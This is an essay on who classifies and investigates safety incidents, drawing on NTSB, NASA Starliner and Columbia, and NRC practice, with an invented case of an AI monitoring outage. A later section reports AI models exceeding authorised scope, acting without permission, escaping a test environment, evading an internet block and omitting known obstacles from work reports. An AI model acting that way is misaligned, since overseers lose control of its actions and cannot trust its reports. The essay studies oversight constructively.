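# Independent adjudication of safety incidents: who decides what counts as a failure

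## What an incident adjudicator decides

In independent adjudication of safety incidents, people with no stake in a safety-critical system decide what a reported problem with it amounts to. The best-known version is in civil aviation, but spaceflight, nuclear power and medicine have their own. Researchers have recently proposed similar arrangements for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

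The operator is the organisation whose system is involved, such as an airline, a space agency or an AI developer. Decision-makers within or above the operator choose whether the system launches, changes or keeps running. A gap is a reported difference between what a system or safeguard did and what it was supposed to do, before anyone has judged how much that difference matters. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Classification is deciding whether a gap is a failure of a given seriousness. An adjudicator is the person or body that makes or reviews the classification and states what happened. Adjudicators include committees inside the operator, hired outsiders and investigation boards. Investigation boards are standing public bodies that establish the causes of accidents and issue recommendations, but do not regulate or punish anyone.

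American lawyers use "adjudication" more narrowly than this report does. Under federal regulation, investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the country's transport investigation board, "are not adjudicatory proceedings" because the board does not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame (FindLaw, *Nature of investigation*). The NTSB is still an adjudicator in the broader sense, since it decides which events to investigate and states what caused them.

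### One report, followed to the end

Suppose an AI developer uses its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) for internal coding. A monitoring tool reads the agents' activity and alerts a person when an agent strays from its task. One Friday evening, a software update disconnects the tool, and the agents keep working. On Monday evening, an engineer notices that there have been no alerts since Friday, finds the fault and reconnects the tool. The company plans to release a new model in ten days.

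The process has six steps: report, classification, investigation, finding, recommendation or order, and closure. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes much the same sequence for a plane crash and notes that the phases overlap.

The engineer has to decide whether to write a report. Writing one takes an evening and may embarrass the colleague who shipped the update, and she faces no consequences for staying silent unless somebody else finds the gap later. Software cannot always report in her place. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The share is presumably higher when the monitor itself is broken.

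Next, somebody must classify the gap, usually the operator's own safety staff. Under NASA's *Reporting, Investigating, and Recordkeeping for Mishaps*, managers responsible for safety at the agency's Langley centre classify an event as Type A, B, C or D, or as a "close call" (NASA's term for a near miss), and notify headquarters. The safety lead at the AI developer could call the three days an acceptable deviation, log the repair and let the release go ahead. If she instead calls them a near miss or the failure of a required safeguard, an investigation starts and the release probably waits. A severe label would set back the product team within the week, while any harm from a mild one would come later and may fall on people outside the company.

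An event can count as a failure even if it causes no harm. Annex 13, the accident investigation standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, the UN agency for aviation), defines a serious incident as one in which "an accident nearly occurred". *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, a page from Malta's air accident investigators (BAAI), says a serious incident differs from an accident only in the result. NASA likewise defines a close call by its potential to cause a mishap, however small the actual damage. Potential is harder to judge in the invented case because nobody watched the agents over the weekend. On Monday night, nobody can tell whether there was a near miss or three uneventful days. Any label at that point is a guess, so a sensible procedure lets the adjudicator revise it.

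AI developers have little guidance on what counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification for AI incidents and no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Legal definitions also differ on whether harm must already have occurred. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers settle in advance which events count as incidents. This helps because the people writing the list don't yet know whose release it will delay, but the provider still decides what goes on it.

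A dispute at NASA shows how much this step can matter. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts on its first crewed flight to the International Space Station. The Space Review's *We failed them* recounts that five thrusters failed on the approach and that for a time the capsule could not move towards the station. The crew docked after recovering four of the thrusters, and NASA later brought the capsule home empty. NASA did not declare the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious class, until February 2026. One criterion for that class is a loss of $2 million or more, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that the flight exceeded the threshold about a hundredfold. NASA may have needed time to total the losses, but the loss of control was clear on the day. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator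 in December 2025, attributed the delay to internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026).

NASA's failure to declare a mishap or close call had effects while the astronauts were still in orbit. Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls NASA Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess* quotes Charlie Precourt, a member of the agency's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, who said that without a declaration it was unclear who owned the risk and who had authority to decide. The panel has since recommended that NASA require a timely declaration. NASA had acted faster after an uncrewed Starliner flight went wrong in 2019, when it designated the anomalies a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004.

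An investigator reconstructs what happened. At an AI developer, this job tends to fall to the company's own engineers, who know where the records are but also have a release to prepare. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need: activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agents could use. It recommends that developers and deployers keep this material and provide it on request. A quick inquiry suits almost everyone involved because it can end once it finds a faulty update. The Space Review quotes Isaacman as writing that investigations after the two uncrewed Starliner flights "often stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause". Thrusters that had failed on both flights failed again with people aboard. An investigation board can improve its reputation by digging further,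 but this takes time. The NTSB aims to finish within 12 to 24 months, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

The finding is the adjudicator's written answer. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, Annex 13 divides the final report into factual information, analysis, conclusions and recommendations, so a reader can accept the facts and still dispute the reasoning. At the NTSB, board members deliberate in public and decide by majority vote, and NTSB slides on the procedure note that members can file dissents. At the AI developer, an executive probably signs off on the finding in private. If the adjudicator blames only a bad update, the company makes one repair. If the adjudicator also finds that nobody was responsible for the tool and that managers had twice turned down a request for a backup alarm, the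 finding reflects badly on those managers, who may well be the people who read the draft.

Once there is a finding, someone must act on it, and the operator can refuse a recommendation but not an order. Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains that the NTSB can recommend changes but cannot compel an airline, a manufacturer or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, the American regulator) to adopt them. This weakness is useful because a body that cannot ground a fleet does not have to defend the cost of grounding one, and so has less reason to soften its finding. Inside an AI developer, the executive who can order a delay is likely to be the one who promised the release date, and so has a reason to soften the finding.

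Finally, closure is the decision that the remedy is in place and the matter is finished. NASA's mishap rule applies from discovery "through corrective action closure", and NTSB staff track the progress of their recommendations by staying in touch with the recipients. By this stage everybody has a reason to finish, because the operator wants the file closed and the investigators have newer cases. For the invented developer, a real check would be to cut the tool off again on purpose and time how long it takes anyone to notice. Starliner flew in 2024 without an equivalent check. NASA's investigators found that the agency had accepted the risk of thruster trouble although nobody had resolved the underlying heat problem.

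### Other people who look at the same event

The same event can prompt several inquiries at once. After an air accident, Airways notes, the NTSB looks for safety lessons, the FAA checks compliance with its rules, and the airline conducts its own review. Adjudication is easy to confuse with reporting, auditing, regulation and litigation. Reporting only discloses the gap. An auditor compares an operator's practice with a standard, usually on a schedule and whether or not anything has gone wrong. An auditor might have noticed months earlier that the monitoring tool had no backup alarm. Regulators write rules and enforce them. Litigation settles a claim between parties on the evidence they bring.

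Internal review comes closest, because it can follow all six steps and will often be faster than outside review, but its reviewers answer to the decision-makers. European law relies heavily on it. Under the EU's AI Act, providers investigate their own incidents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the result. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses the example of aviation to argue that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate institutions, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

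### Three questions in one

People who ask whether a three-day outage was a failure often also want to know what happened and who is to blame.

Logs and interviews can establish what happened, such as when the monitoring tool lost its connection on Friday and how many tasks the agents completed before Monday evening. Whether this was a failure depends on a standard as well as on the facts. If the developer had promised to monitor all internal agents at all times, the outage broke the promise even if every agent behaved perfectly. If it had promised only to sample their work each week, the same outage might be tolerable. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there was a failure, which is why it matters so much who classifies the incident. Assigning blame requires a further inquiry into what particular people knew, what their duties were and what they could have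 done. If an engineer followed a bad procedure exactly, there was a failure but she is not at fault.

Aviation rules keep accident investigation separate from assigning blame. ICAO's *Accident Investigation* (2018) states that Annex 13 investigations have nothing to do with blame or liability, and ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any proceedings to apportion them to be separate. CAA Sri Lanka's *Aircraft Accident and Incidents* likewise defines "causes" so that identifying one does not assign fault. In the United States, courts cannot take the NTSB's probable cause as evidence. The NTSB describes this bar as a way to keep its investigations focused on safety. If a crash turns out to be a crime, the FBI or the police take the lead.

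In practice, these questions get mixed up again as soon as a classification becomes public. According to SpacePolicyOnline, when Isaacman announced the Type A classification, he took care to say that it reflected the cost of the flight and what could have happened, and that he was not comparing the flight with the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, which belong to the same class. Managers who expect the public to see a classification as a judgment of them have one more reason to delay it.

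### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean at least four things for an adjudicator, which can be independent in one sense but not the others.

Independence of appointment concerns who chooses the adjudicators and who can remove them. The president nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms (NTSB, 2024), and the board is outside both the Department of Transportation and the FAA. The team that investigated Starliner had much less independence of this kind, because NASA, the agency under examination, chartered it in February 2025 and chose both its members and when it would start. The team's report was still severe, perhaps partly because NASA's leadership had changed by then and the people receiving the criticism were not the ones who had run the flight.

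An adjudicator's financial independence depends on who pays it and whether its decision could affect that payment. Even if an AI developer hires an outside firm whose staff have never met its engineers, the firm would know that a finding the developer dislikes could lose it the next contract.

An adjudicator has independence of information if it can get evidence that the operator would rather not give. Companies that take part in an NTSB investigation sign a form agreeing not to withhold anything relevant, and the NTSB can expel them for conduct that harms the inquiry. The public may not see everything the adjudicator finds. The Starliner investigators drew on 66 interviews for their account of the organisation, but NASA released their report with passages blacked out, some at Boeing's direction.

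The last kind, independence of career, is the hardest to write into a statute because it concerns where adjudicators have worked and where they hope to work next. People whose prospects depend on a programme can be influenced without being threatened. Witnesses in the Starliner inquiry routinely said that managers in the crew programme could only succeed if the capsule launched. A public official with a fixed term and a guaranteed salary can be in a similar position if only the companies she examines would later employ her for her skills. Capture, in which a checking body regularly serves those it checks, can begin this way without a bribe or an order.

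### The people who know the system

These kinds of independence are hard to combine with knowledge of the system, which every adjudicator needs. The people who know the system best usually work for the operator or depend on the operator for their living. Strangers would have no stake in the invented outage, but they might spend a month learning what the monitoring tool does and still not know which log to ask for.

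The NTSB has about 400 employees and handles between 1,200 and 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year (its own pages give different numbers), in addition to those in other modes of transport. NTSB's *The Party System* describes how the agency admits manufacturers, airlines and others as "parties" to an investigation when they can supply expertise. Their specialists help gather the facts and check the factual reports for accuracy. Parties may not send lawyers. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the report, but they can submit proposed findings, which go into the public file.

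This compromise only partly solves the problem. Whoever helps gather the facts has some influence over which facts are available to analyse, and someone who does not know the aircraft will find it hard to spot an omission. *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB by the American research institute RAND, recommended strengthening the party process.

The dependence is greater with AI because the developer often holds the logs and the model as well as the expertise, and even its own staff may not know why the model behaved as it did. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could only suggest that several changes may have caused the flattery in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

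## What happens when the operator classifies its own incidents

An operator that classifies its own incident also pays for any follow-up required. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much this could bias the classification.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose that acting on a gap costs C, including repairs and delay, and prevents a harm costing L that would otherwise occur with probability p. Ignoring the gap then costs p × L on average, so acting pays when p is greater than C/L. If C is $10 million and L is $500 million, acting pays when the probability of harm is above 2%.

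Few people who make such a decision bear the whole of either cost. Someone who bears a fraction a of C and a fraction b of L gains from acting only if p is greater than (a/b) × (C/L). With the same $10 million and $500 million, the thresholds look like this:

| Who decides | Share of C | Share of L | Acts when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears both costs in full | All | All | 2% |
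| An operator whose failures mostly hurt other people | All | A tenth | 20% |
| An official whom the public blames for any disaster | A tenth | All | 0.2% |
| Someone with no stake | None | None | No threshold |

If a gap has a 5% chance of causing $500 million in harm, the expected harm is $25 million, and a $10 million repair is worth making. But the operator expects to bear only $2.5 million of that harm, so it leaves the gap unrepaired. This can happen even if everyone at the company is honest, because the repair would cost the company more than it expects to save.

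The official makes the opposite mistake. At a probability of 0.5%, the repair still costs $10 million but prevents only $2.5 million of expected harm. She bears $1 million of the cost and avoids $2.5 million of blame, so she orders the repair. Operators often complain that regulators demand too much, and in this example the complaint is reasonable.

The formula divides zero by zero for a person with no stake. He has no reason to lean either way, but he also has no reason to prefer a threshold of 2% to one of 20%, or to read the file carefully. Removing his stake eliminates a bad threshold, but a good one still has to come from criteria that somebody writes down in advance.

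In principle, an operator can set the right threshold without an outsider. If it bears the same fraction of both costs, even a tenth of each, it will act at 2%. In theory, a law that made operators pay for all the harm they cause would have this effect. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and the manager who signs the label does not bear the costs in the same proportions as the company. His bonus may depend on this quarter's launch, and he may have left by the time the harm occurs.

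The model also treats p as known. In practice, the person who classifies a gap often estimates p too, and a conveniently low estimate can excuse the gap just as a high threshold can. If p is really 5% and the safety lead writes down 1%, even a decision-maker with the correct threshold of 2% will let the gap stand, and nobody has to argue that the risk is worth taking.

### Foam on the space shuttle

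The best-documented case of an operator misclassifying its own incidents is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts in February 2003. In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced two decades of decisions about the insulating foam that kept ice from forming on the shuttle's external fuel tank. Pieces of the foam broke off during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew.

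NASA's original requirements did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed any debris from its critical zone, because parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. Yet on the shuttle's first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had trouble clearing the flight if they had known about the debris in advance. Debris damaged the orbiter on every later flight too.

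If NASA managers classified a problem as an "In-Flight Anomaly", a named part of the agency had to fix it, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge where the tank joined the orbiter. The first known loss there was in 1983, on flight STS-7. NASA labelled it an anomaly and closed the file once technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles, although nobody had corrected the foam. After the second loss, in 1990, engineers poked small holes in nearby foam to let trapped gas escape, relying on a theory of the cause that NASA was still studying thirteen years later.

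The third known loss of the foam, in 1992, caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. Two offices opened anomalies and closed them for incompatible reasons, either of which allowed the next launch. One called the damage an "accepted flight risk", which under NASA's definitions meant a real threat that the agency could not eliminate and had chosen to tolerate. The other said the foam was not a safety issue, which meant there was no threat at all.

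There had also been a near miss in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the orbiter Atlantis. The crew inspected the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robot arm, and their commander later said the craft looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. The missing tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate. He told the investigators that without the plate, hot gas might have burned through on the way down.

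The strict "anomaly" label lost some of its force over these years. In 1992, for the first time, NASA launched a shuttle while a foam anomaly from the previous flight was still open. After heavy tile damage in 1997, it kept an anomaly open through nine more flights while engineers tried remedies. NASA then closed it, saying that foam loss from that part of the tank had fallen to an "acceptable level", which according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board was only the level before 1997.

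### The label for STS-112

On 7 October 2002, a piece of the left bipod ramp, about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, came off during the launch of STS-112 and tore the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. The decision belonged to a control board under Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, who was also responsible for the programme's schedule. The board rejected the recommendation and instead gave the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy.

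An action did not hold up a launch. The engineers' answer was due on 5 December, almost four weeks after the planned launch of the next flight, STS-113. The deadline later slipped until after the flight after that, Columbia's STS-107 (missions did not fly in numerical order). NASA had previously classified every bipod loss it knew about as an anomaly.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed the change partly to habit and partly to schedule pressure. NASA had promised the White House and Congress a nearly finished space station, and the key launch was due on 19 February 2004. Meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. If STS-113 had been delayed past early December, the crew aboard the station would have exceeded their 180-day limit and NASA would have missed the 2004 date. Senior managers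 told the investigators that there was no undue pressure, but the investigators believed the workforce, who said there was.

At a review on 31 October, the manager of the tank project argued that STS-113 was safe to fly. He said that the ramp's design had not changed and that the people who applied the foam each had more than 20 years' experience. He also said that the chance of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights", and that in 112 flights foam had never done damage that endangered an orbiter. The statement about the design was false. The workers' experience was not reassuring, since foam they had applied had come off before, and an unchanged chance of losing foam was still a problem if that chance was already high.

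The record of 112 flights proves little, though it probably sounded like the strongest point. If foam had a 1% chance of destroying the orbiter on each flight, 112 flights without a loss would still happen about one time in three.

NASA's headquarters safety office, which was outside the shuttle programme, might have caught these mistakes, but it told the same meeting that there was a 99% chance that no foam would come off that area. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the calculation behind this figure "sleight-of-hand". The safety office had left out the three earlier losses and had counted the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam. It had also treated flights without usable photographs as flights without losses.

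The investigators found seven foam losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. That count relies on hindsight, because it includes Columbia's last flight and two losses discovered only when the investigators had NASA search its old images. But even the four losses NASA knew about in October 2002 would have given a rate between 5% and 6%.

The agency's head of safety, who answered to a different part of NASA, did question the reasoning. After some discussion, the meeting improved the description of foam loss, changing it from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", but left the decision as it was, and the launch went ahead.

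Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. The documents from its readiness review don't discuss the STS-112 foam, because the rules required discussion only of anomalies and it had not been classified as one. According to the Space.com article *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, foam hit the left wing 81.7 seconds after liftoff. Engineers and managers then made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. In the text reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the investigators also counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Shuttle managers declined to obtain the pictures and treated the strike as a maintenance matter. The orbiter broke up during re-entry on 1 February. NASA's control board afterwards classified the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly.

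The threshold model explains only part of this. The schedule did make delay more expensive, but NASA also bore a great deal of L. It lost astronauts and an orbiter and had to stop flying, and its managers clearly felt more than a tenth of that loss. Their larger error was in their estimate of p. NASA had a serious estimate to start from. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback put the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about one in 1,000 per flight and attributed some 40% of that risk to debris. NASA praised the study but, in the investigators' view, never fully used it.

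### How a deviation becomes normal

The investigators borrowed a phrase for this from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had studied the earlier Challenger disaster. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA had kept flying even though gas had damaged O-rings on previous flights.

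In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that NASA managers had mostly followed the rules, though many people had concluded that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Each time engineers found damage to a booster joint, they analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety and recorded the damage as acceptable. The next flight's damage then looked ordinary by comparison. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen in good faith when a group compares each new event with the last one it accepted instead of with the original requirement.

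The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated Challenger, wrote in a passage quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong", but NASA had taken each successful flight with eroded seals as evidence of safety. He added that when engineering could not keep up with the launch schedule, people altered the criteria subtly and "often with apparently logical arguments".

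The main criticism of Vaughan's account, made by the sociologist Charles Perrow in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, is that it gives too little weight to power. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Perrow saw this as people with authority getting their way, and he thought that calling it culture obscured who had done what.

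The Columbia accident supports both accounts. From 1983 to 2002, engineers, contractors and managers all gradually came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem, and nobody had to overrule anyone. In October 2002, however, the photo analysts asked for the stricter classification, and a board under the programme manager refused. Three months later, managers refused to obtain pictures that engineers wanted.

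The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If the problem is power, it helps to take the decision away from the person responsible for meeting the launch date. This does much less against drift, because an engineer who has no schedule to keep but has seen the same twenty years of safe landings may well agree that foam is nothing to worry about. NASA's headquarters safety office is arguably an example of this. To resist drift, someone has to keep checking the system against what it was originally supposed to do.

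### An authority with no launch date

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board addressed both problems in recommendation 7.5-1. It asked NASA to set up an independent technical authority that would decide what was and was not an anomalous event. The authority would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost, and headquarters would fund it directly. It would also own the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant waivers from them. The recommendation matched the organisational cause that Hal Gehman, the board's chairman, gave for the accident: "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances" (quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal).

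The threshold model suggests a problem with this design. An engineer who bears none of C but would take some of the blame for L has a threshold of zero, so she should object to any risk. No shuttle flight had ever met the debris requirement, so an authority that enforced it literally would have grounded the fleet. The authority could still let a shuttle fly with foam loss, but it would have to sign a specific waiver and give its reasons. In October 2002, people at a meeting changed one phrase on a slide, which made such a waiver unnecessary.

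NASA did create a technical authority, which it first gave to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers known as warrant holders. Within a few years NASA replaced the warrants with a looser arrangement that continues today. Engineering, safety and medical staff at NASA's centres hold technical authority in a chain separate from the programme managers, and they can take a disagreement up to the head of the agency. They are closer to the work than a small office at headquarters would be, but also closer to the programmes, which provide much of the work at their centres.

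It is hard to tell how well NASA's technical authorities have worked, because a gap that one of them catches early rarely makes the news. The long delay in declaring Starliner's 2024 flight a mishap is one discouraging sign, since NASA had had them for well over a decade by then.

### When a developer shelves its own model

Operators do not always choose the convenient label. NASA, for example, labelled foam losses as anomalies for years. More recently, in September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of a new model because of its own tests.

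OpenAI confirmed that it had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model planned for October, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in areas such as "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised and telling them accurately what work it had done. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

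OpenAI's staff were deciding on a release rather than classifying an accident, but like NASA's control board, they had to decide whether a gap they had found should hold up a launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that there is "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (whether a model does what people intend).

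OpenAI has said little about how it reached the decision, but several things probably made it easier. First, it could compare measurements of its models' behaviour. After its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. In the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. With results like these, it is easy to see when a later model does worse, and hard to explain the difference away. NASA's managers had no comparable test for foam and could rely only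 on past landings.

The delay also did OpenAI limited harm. The company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release only weeks earlier, and it had a replacement ready within two months. The timing was bad, since OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic and had a developer conference the next day. But nobody had to admit to a past mistake, as Dittemore's board would have had to if it had decided that foam had been dangerous all along.

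Finally, OpenAI would have borne an unusually large share of the harm, because a model that misreports its own work annoys paying customers. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how, on 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused much of the work on its most capable models. Another release that went wrong in October could have been very expensive for the company. In the model's terms, C was low and b was high, so even a purely self-interested operator might have stopped. We can therefore learn little from this case about what OpenAI would do with a gap that mostly endangered strangers, in a quieter year, with no older model to sell.

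Outsiders could verify very little of this except that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the newspaper's report did not name them. Without the tests, the scores or the pass mark, nobody outside could tell whether the model had failed badly or narrowly, or whether disappointing performance or the timing had also kept it from release. It is still reasonable to believe OpenAI when it reports a fault in its own product, because the admission does it some harm, but a clean result reported by the company would deserve less trust.

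The public had more information about the model that OpenAI did release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes alignment evaluations by Apollo Research and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Results from outside tests can differ from a developer's own. GPT-6 Astra looked far better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scope test, yet Mint reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The two tests measured different things, so both results may be right, but a developer that relied only on its own test would have missed what AISI found.

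OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the scrapped update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's own summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

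That sounds close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and only slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept the fault. Outsiders cannot tell without GPT-6.1's scores, although OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the weakness.

OpenAI runs some risk of the drift that Vaughan described. If it judges its next model against GPT-6.2, a model that leaves out just as many obstacles will show no regression. OpenAI could guard against this by keeping a fixed standard for honest reporting and publishing every model's results, including those of models it shelves. Even then, outsiders would see mainly the cases that the company had decided to take seriously. Someone outside the company would have to read a sample of the incidents it filed as minor to find out whether it also labels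 everyday incidents fairly.

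## How a panel reaches a decision: criteria, blinded files and appeals

An outsider reviewing a sample of a developer's minor incidents would need a standard to judge them against and a way to resolve disagreements with a second reviewer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, has been refining such a standard since 2000. Medical researchers have focused more on the reviewers, mainly by hiding facts from them that could sway their judgment.

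### From a broken pump to a colour

NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) explains how the agency decides the seriousness of faults its inspectors find at nuclear plants. NRC rates each finding green, white, yellow or red, with red the most serious, and these ratings help determine how closely it supervises the plant afterwards.

The inspector first has to identify a "performance deficiency". Under NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026), this means naming a requirement that the plant's owner did not meet and explaining why the owner could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the problem. If a pump breaks because of a poor maintenance procedure, the deficiency is the procedure, not the broken pump. If nobody did anything wrong, the failure gets no colour, however dangerous it was, and NRC has to deal with it in some other way. A colour therefore implies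 that the owner could have done better, which gives owners an extra reason to contest it.

The inspector then works through screening questions that identify minor deficiencies, which NRC does not count as findings, and deficiencies that are clearly green. Inspectors can also drop an issue if it is unclear whether any rule applies, finding out would take a lot of work, and the issue would be green at worst. For most of the serious faults in reactor equipment, a risk analyst estimates how much the deficiency added to the yearly chance of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt.

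| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Above 1 in 1,000,000 and up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000 and up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 |

A parallel scale, with limits ten times lower, covers large early releases of radioactive material.

Suppose a broken backup generator raises the chance of core damage by 3 in 10,000 per year while it stays broken. If it was broken for a tenth of a year, it added 3 in 100,000, and the finding is yellow. If it was broken for only ten days, it added about 8 in 1,000,000, and the finding is white. The colour can depend on when the generator broke, which may be hard to establish if nobody tried to start it in the meantime.

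NRC set these limits in advance, so its analysts have a fixed threshold that people with no stake would otherwise lack. But an analyst can still underestimate the risk, so NRC has a second analyst review the calculation. The reviewer has at least five working days to check whether the assumptions are reasonable, how the first analyst handled uncertainty and whether the result fits with similar past cases.

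### Two models of the same reactor

Plant owners and the NRC use separate computer models to calculate the risk of core damage. *Atomic Speedometers* (Lochbaum, 2015), by a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared their results for yellow and red findings since 2000. The NRC's figure was higher in all twelve comparisons. It was twice the owner's figure at the Oconee plant and nearly 800 times the owner's figure for a flooding problem at Watts Bar.

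The middle of Lochbaum's range is about a tenfold difference, and the white and yellow bands each span a factor of ten. So in a typical case from his list, switching to the owner's model would have lowered the finding by about one colour.

Lochbaum concluded that both sets of models were useless until they agreed better. But his comparison probably overstates the typical gap, because he looked only at findings that NRC had rated yellow or red. If NRC's model gave a lower figure than the owner's, the finding would often have been rated green or white and left off his list. This selection cannot easily explain an 800-fold difference, however, and whose model NRC uses would matter even if the difference were much smaller.

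An owner may have good reason to give a lower figure than NRC. NRC's models use industry-average equipment failure rates, while the owner may know that its pumps are better than average or that its operators have practised a workaround. NRC's analysts often talk to the owner's staff while preparing a preliminary figure. In a 2002 review, NRC's inspector general asked for guidance on how to use owners' risk assessments and criticised one of NRC's own simplified methods for giving overly cautious results that analysts later had to change.

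Some people in the field wanted to go further and drop NRC's models. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* describes how NRC staff studied alternatives, including owners' models, in the first half of 2016. In a speech printed in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), the speaker opposed the change because the agency's own models let it decide independently and not every owner's model would meet its needs. NRC has kept its models, so it can take an owner's calculation as evidence without having to accept the answer. An AI regulator with no tests of its own could not do this.

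### Four votes, a conference and an appeal

Four NRC managers must approve a white, yellow or red finding before the NRC can issue it. NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026) gives one vote each to the office that made the finding, the division that runs the inspection programme, the relevant technical staff and the enforcement office. All four must at least "generally accept" the outcome, though the vote does not have to be unanimous. If they cannot, each writes a page setting out their position and they meet again, usually within two weeks. If that does not settle the dispute, it goes to their superiors.

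A single manager therefore cannot easily impose or block a colour. But all four work for the NRC, and one of them represents the office whose finding is under review. They also know which plant they are judging, who owns it and what happened there before.

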